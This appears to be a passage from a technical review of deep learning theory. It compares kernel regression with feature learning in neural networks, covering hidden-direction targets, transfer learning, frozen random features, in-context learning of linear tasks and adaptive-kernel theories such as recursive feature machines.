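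The advantage therefore depends on the training algorithm as well as the network. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) proves that ordinary stochastic gradient descent needs about d^(k−1) steps here. Earlier lower bounds covered only a variant that keeps the length of the weight vector fixed.

Targets with several hidden directions behave similarly. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) proves that a network can learn typical targets of this kind from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors. In its experiments, the required sample size was d^α, with α falling towards 1 as d increased. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) finds a threshold in n/d above which gradient descent on a two-layer network learns the hidden directions, and connects the threshold to grokking.

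These results assume Gaussian or similarly symmetric inputs, a small, fixed number of hidden directions, and often a modified training procedure. The assumption about the kernel is less restrictive than it looks. Kernel regression with a fixed kernel always predicts a weighted sum of the labels, with weights that don't depend on the labels. *On Kernel Regression with Data-Dependent Kernels* (Simon, 2022) shows that the best predictor of this form uses the target's prior covariance as its kernel. If u is equally likely to point in any direction, that covariance treats all directions alike, so no fixed kernel can beat the d³ barrier in the example on average over hidden directions. A specialised kernel can do better only if we know something about u in advance, as the designer of a convolutional network does about images.

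### When the gap closes

If kernels are so inefficient at finding hidden directions, it is surprising that they come close to networks on some image tasks. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, explain this by the distribution of the inputs. In their model the target depends on d_0 of the d coordinates, after a suitable rotation. These coordinates have variance s, and the rest have variance 1. They proved that a kernel that treats all directions alike needs about D^q examples to learn a polynomial of degree q, where

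D = max(d_0, d/s).

With d = 1,024 and d_0 = 16, learning a quadratic function takes on the order of a million examples when s = 1, about 4,000 when s = 16, and 256 when s = 64. In the last case, the kernel does as well as it would if the 16 relevant directions were known in advance. Feature learning can add little when most of the inputs' variation lies in the directions that determine the label.

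For images, both the labels and most of the pixel variation depend mainly on coarse, low-frequency patterns. Ghorbani and colleagues tested the explanation by removing this match. On ordinary Fashion-MNIST, a two-layer network and its kernels had similar accuracy. As they added noise to the fine detail of both training and test images, all the methods became less accurate, but the kernels' accuracy fell much faster. Replacing the coarse patterns with noise had the same effect, both on Fashion-MNIST and in a comparison of a small convolutional network with its kernel on CIFAR-10.

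The experiments support the explanation, although the paper's theorem about networks covers only which functions they can approximate. In the synthetic experiments, the trained network's error also rose as s fell, though less than the kernel's. Ghorbani and colleagues did not explain this.

### Transfer learning

Practitioners often train a network on one task, then replace its output layer and train the new layer on another task that has fewer examples. The earlier layers affect what the new layer learns only through their feature kernel. In the NTK limit, pretraining does not change that kernel, so it has no effect on the second task. Yang and Hu proved that this is also true when the second stage trains all the layers, starting from a new output layer.

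One objection is that useful features need not be single units. The output is a weighted sum of the units, and it changes even though no single unit changes much, so other weighted sums can change too. Researchers who study the insides of networks often look at such sums, for instance the principal components of the activities. In the network with 10,000 units, a sum whose squared weights add up to 1 changes by about 1 if the weights line up with the changes from training, but by only about 0.01 if they are random.

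The objection is therefore right that some features change, but this doesn't enable transfer. Gradient descent on a new output layer depends on the feature kernel, which averages over all the units, so the effect of the few sums that moved vanishes as the width grows.

A better objection is that pretraining changes the function the network starts from on the second task, if the output layer is kept. The function f_1 learned in pretraining then replaces the random starting function f_0 in the earlier formula for a trained wide network, so the network only has to learn the difference between the new target and f_1. Where the new examples don't determine the function, the trained network keeps part of f_1, which can improve predictions on new inputs.

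But such transfer requires the outputs of the two tasks to correlate. Suppose f_1 and the new target both have mean square 1 and their correlation is ρ. The difference between them has mean square 2 − 2ρ. If this difference is spread over the kernel's modes in the same way as the new target, the noiseless test error is 2 − 2ρ times what it would be if training started from zero. With ρ = 0.8, the error falls by 60%. With ρ = 0 it doubles, and if the second task is the first with the signs of the labels reversed (ρ = −1), it quadruples.

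Yet the reversed task needs the same features as the original. If two image tasks both depend on recognising eyes, a network that has learned an eye detector could use it for either. Pretraining helps a fixed kernel only if eyes push the output in the same direction in both tasks. Such transfer exists, but it is too weak to explain why pretraining helps with such a wide range of tasks. Yang and Hu's few-shot image experiment kept the output layer, so the NTK limit could use a shifted starting function, but it still did far worse than the feature-learning limit.

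A kernel model could still describe fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues used the kernel of a pretrained language model, and that kernel contains whatever features pretraining produced. The argument is that the NTK of an untrained network can't explain where those features came from.

### Whether random features are enough

A more radical reply is that an infinitely wide layer doesn't need to learn features because it already has all of them. Sernau (2024), in *Infinite Width Models That Work*, proves a version of this. If the hidden units have density p(ω) over their parameters ω, training the layer moves the units and changes the density to some p'(ω). When p is positive everywhere, we can get the same function by leaving the units where they are and multiplying the output weight of each one by p'(ω)/p(ω). Sernau concludes that freezing the hidden layer has no effect on the quality of the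 final model.

The theorem shows that frozen features can represent the function, but not that training would find it from a limited number of examples. The required output weights can be enormous. With d = 100, only about one random direction in 20 million lies within 60 degrees of a given direction u. To imitate a layer whose units have all turned that close to u, we must multiply the output weights of these rare units by about 20 million and set the others to zero. Kernel regression is biased towards functions with small norms, so it would return a different function that fits the same examples. The sample sizes in the table above reflect this difficulty.

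Sernau's experiment gives separate and stronger evidence that the choice of optimiser matters. Sernau trained a six-layer transformer on C4, a large collection of web text, with several replacements for the model's feed-forward blocks. Blocks with a frozen first layer did better than a standard kernel version of the same width, although neither could learn features in that layer. The standard version models stochastic gradient descent, whereas people usually train transformers with Adam. A kernel version that models a slightly modified Adam closely matched the performance of the frozen blocks over a wide range of widths.

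So part of the usual gap between networks and kernel models can come from the optimiser. The experiment did not show that the new kernel matches blocks that learn features, which Sernau leaves to future work. (The kernel in the paper also covers only the last layer of each block, so in the present terminology it is closer to an NNGP kernel than to the full NTK.)

Evidence suggests that a gap between networks and kernels remains after allowing for the optimiser. Vyas and colleagues used the same settings for the network and its kernels, and the network's error still fell faster with more data. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the work of Yang and Hu to adaptive optimisers such as Adam, and again finds that either the features change during training or training follows a generalised form of kernel descent in which pretraining is still useless.

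### In-context learning with a fixed kernel

A language model can often work out a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) shows that, in one well-studied case, this ability doesn't require learned features, though it might seem to.

Each task in this setting is a vector β with d Gaussian entries. Each input contains L example pairs (x_i, y_i), where y_i is β · x_i plus noise, and one more vector x_(L+1). The model must predict β · x_(L+1). Training uses a fixed pool of T tasks, and testing uses new ones.

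The training objective doesn't reward generalising to new tasks. Every training context comes from one of the T known tasks, so the best predictor for the training distribution averages the predictions of those tasks, weighting each task by how well it fits the examples. Turnbull and Simon call this the memorising solution. The best predictor for new tasks, the generalising solution, is ridge regression on the L examples in the context.

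To find out which of these kernel regression learns, they worked out the modes of kernels that treat all directions of the combined input alike. As the number of training contexts grows, learning goes through three phases:

1. The kernel learns a linear function of x_(L+1), which amounts to using the average training task for every context.
2. It learns the cubic function (Σ_i y_i x_i) · x_(L+1), with some corrections. When L is much larger than d, the sum in brackets is nearly proportional to β, whether or not β was in the training pool, so the kernel now predicts well on new tasks. This takes roughly L²d²/2 contexts.
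3. It learns polynomials of higher degree, which depend on the particular tasks in the pool. Predictions move towards the nearest training task, and the error on new tasks rises again.

The generalising solution is thus approximately the memorising solution cut off at degree three. This explains why some models acquire in-context learning during training and later lose it. The approximation is rough for short contexts, because the cubic term recovers only a fraction L/(L + d + 1) of the true task, which is 64% when d = 8 and L = 16.

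Exact kernel regression used at most 50,000 contexts, too few to reach the third phase, so Turnbull and Simon also trained networks with frozen random features. With d = 4 and L = 5, the error on new tasks fell below that of the memorising solution at around 10⁵ to 10⁶ contexts and rose again after about 10⁷. Another run used only four training tasks in three dimensions, chosen to have mean zero and equal variance in every direction. The network generalised almost perfectly and had not started to memorise after a billion contexts. On this account, generalisation depends on how closely the statistics of the training tasks resemble a Gaussian, rather than on how many tasks there are.

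They then tested this on 12-layer transformers, which do learn features. They trained each transformer with Adam on a pool of 256 tasks. The pools had the same mean and covariance and differed mainly in their fourth-order statistics, which measure how heavy the tails of the task distribution are compared with a Gaussian. All the transformers first approached the generalising solution. The transformer trained on an ordinary Gaussian pool then began to memorise. Memorisation started later with a symmetric pool whose fourth-order term was 0.3 times its original size, and didn't start during the run when that term was removed.

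This is good evidence against the claim that in-context learning requires learned features. It is compatible with the argument about transfer, because each input already contains examples of the new task, and one fixed function of the whole context can serve every task. But the main kernel experiments used a kernel built for this problem, with a linear dependence on x_(L+1) and no even-degree polynomials. Turnbull and Simon expect ordinary kernels to behave the same way with more data, and add that feature learning makes in-context learning more efficient. They studied only linear tasks with Gaussian inputs. The transformer result shows that the same statistics matter when features can change, but not that transformers compute with the same modes.

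### Kernels that adapt to the task

Between a fixed kernel and a full description of a network, there are theories in which the kernel itself responds to the labels. Simon asked what the ideal kernel would be if we could choose it after seeing the data. One answer is

k*(x, x') = E[f(x)f(x') | data],

the average product of the target's values under the posterior. With noiseless labels, its matrix on the training set is yyᵀ, and regression with it gives exactly the posterior mean. This is useless as a method, since anyone who could compute k* would already know the posterior mean. But it suggests what a good adapted kernel looks like. It should have a few dominant modes, and they should line up with the labels.

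Trained networks show both features. Simon trained a small convolutional network on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 and found that the kernel became more aligned with the labels. The number of modes that mattered fell quickly, then rose again as the network began to overfit.

If the target is drawn from a Gaussian process, the best fixed kernel already gives the posterior mean, and adapting the kernel gains nothing. A target with a hidden direction is not drawn from a Gaussian process, which is why adapting the kernel can help so much.

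Radhakrishnan and co-workers turned this into a practical algorithm, the recursive feature machine. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) sets out the steps. The kernel measures distance with an adjustable matrix M, for example as exp(−(x − x')ᵀM(x − x')/γ²), and M starts as the identity.

1. Fit the data by kernel regression with the current M.
2. At each training input, compute the gradient g of the fitted function with respect to the input, and average the matrices ggᵀ.
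3. Replace M by a power of this average, usually its square root, and return to step 1.

Suppose the fitted function's squared slope averages 9 along one direction and 0.09 along another. Taking square roots gives M the entries 3 and 0.3, so squared distances along the first direction now count ten times as much as those along the second. The next fit can vary quickly along the direction in which the target does, and it needs fewer examples to learn that the other direction is irrelevant.

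*Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) explains why the procedure can get started. The first fit, with M equal to the identity, mostly captures the low-degree part of the target, but its average gradient matrix still identifies the hidden directions, so one update is enough to stretch the kernel along them. The original algorithm is based on a pattern researchers had observed in the weights of trained networks. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) proposes an alternative derived from first principles.

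Other theories start from a Bayesian network and ask how conditioning on the labels changes its kernel. In the simplest ones the kernel is only multiplied by a number Q. The prediction becomes

Qk(x, X)(QK + δI)⁻¹y = k(x, X)(K + (δ/Q)I)⁻¹y,

which is the original kernel with a different ridge parameter. Such a change retunes the regularisation but can't pick out a direction. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) reports that theories of this type already match the test error of fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where few people believe that these networks learn strong representations. Convolutional networks need a richer description, with separate changes for different parts of the image. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, likewise distinguish rescaling a kernel from adapting it. The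 two can coincide, and *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* (2025) shows that they do, under certain approximations, in a two-layer linear network.

Fuller theories let the shape of the kernel change. In *Beyond NNGP* (2026), the posterior selects a kernel by balancing how well regression with that kernel fits the labels against how improbable it is in a random network. The selected kernel differs from the NNGP kernel unless all the labels are zero. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) derives predictors of this type for deep networks. The likelihood must grow with the width, or the prior on the weights would outweigh the data and the kernel wouldn't adapt.

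Dynamical mean-field theory describes gradient descent itself, and Huang and Deng present it as the main way of following features beyond the fixed-kernel limit. In a very wide layer, units affect one another only through averages over the layer, which are kernels that compare every pair of inputs at every pair of training times. To solve the theory, one guesses the kernels, simulates typical units under them, recomputes the averages and repeats until the kernels stop changing. With 100 examples and 100 time steps, each kernel is a table of 10,000 by 10,000 numbers, so the calculation quickly becomes impractical.

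*Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (2025) uses scaling arguments to estimate when features emerge and how many examples this requires, without solving for the kernels in full. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) applies a simpler kernel theory to networks with ten hidden layers, whereas earlier adaptive-kernel studies reached only two to four. The theory predicts learning and generalisation accurately, especially at moderate depth and with moderate amounts of data relative to width.

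*Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) notes that the infinite-width feature-learning limit describes wide convolutional networks well on simple tasks such as CIFAR-10, but is too optimistic when the dataset is large compared with the model, as it is in studies of scaling laws. It therefore lets the amount of data grow in proportion to the width, but can solve that case only for linear networks.
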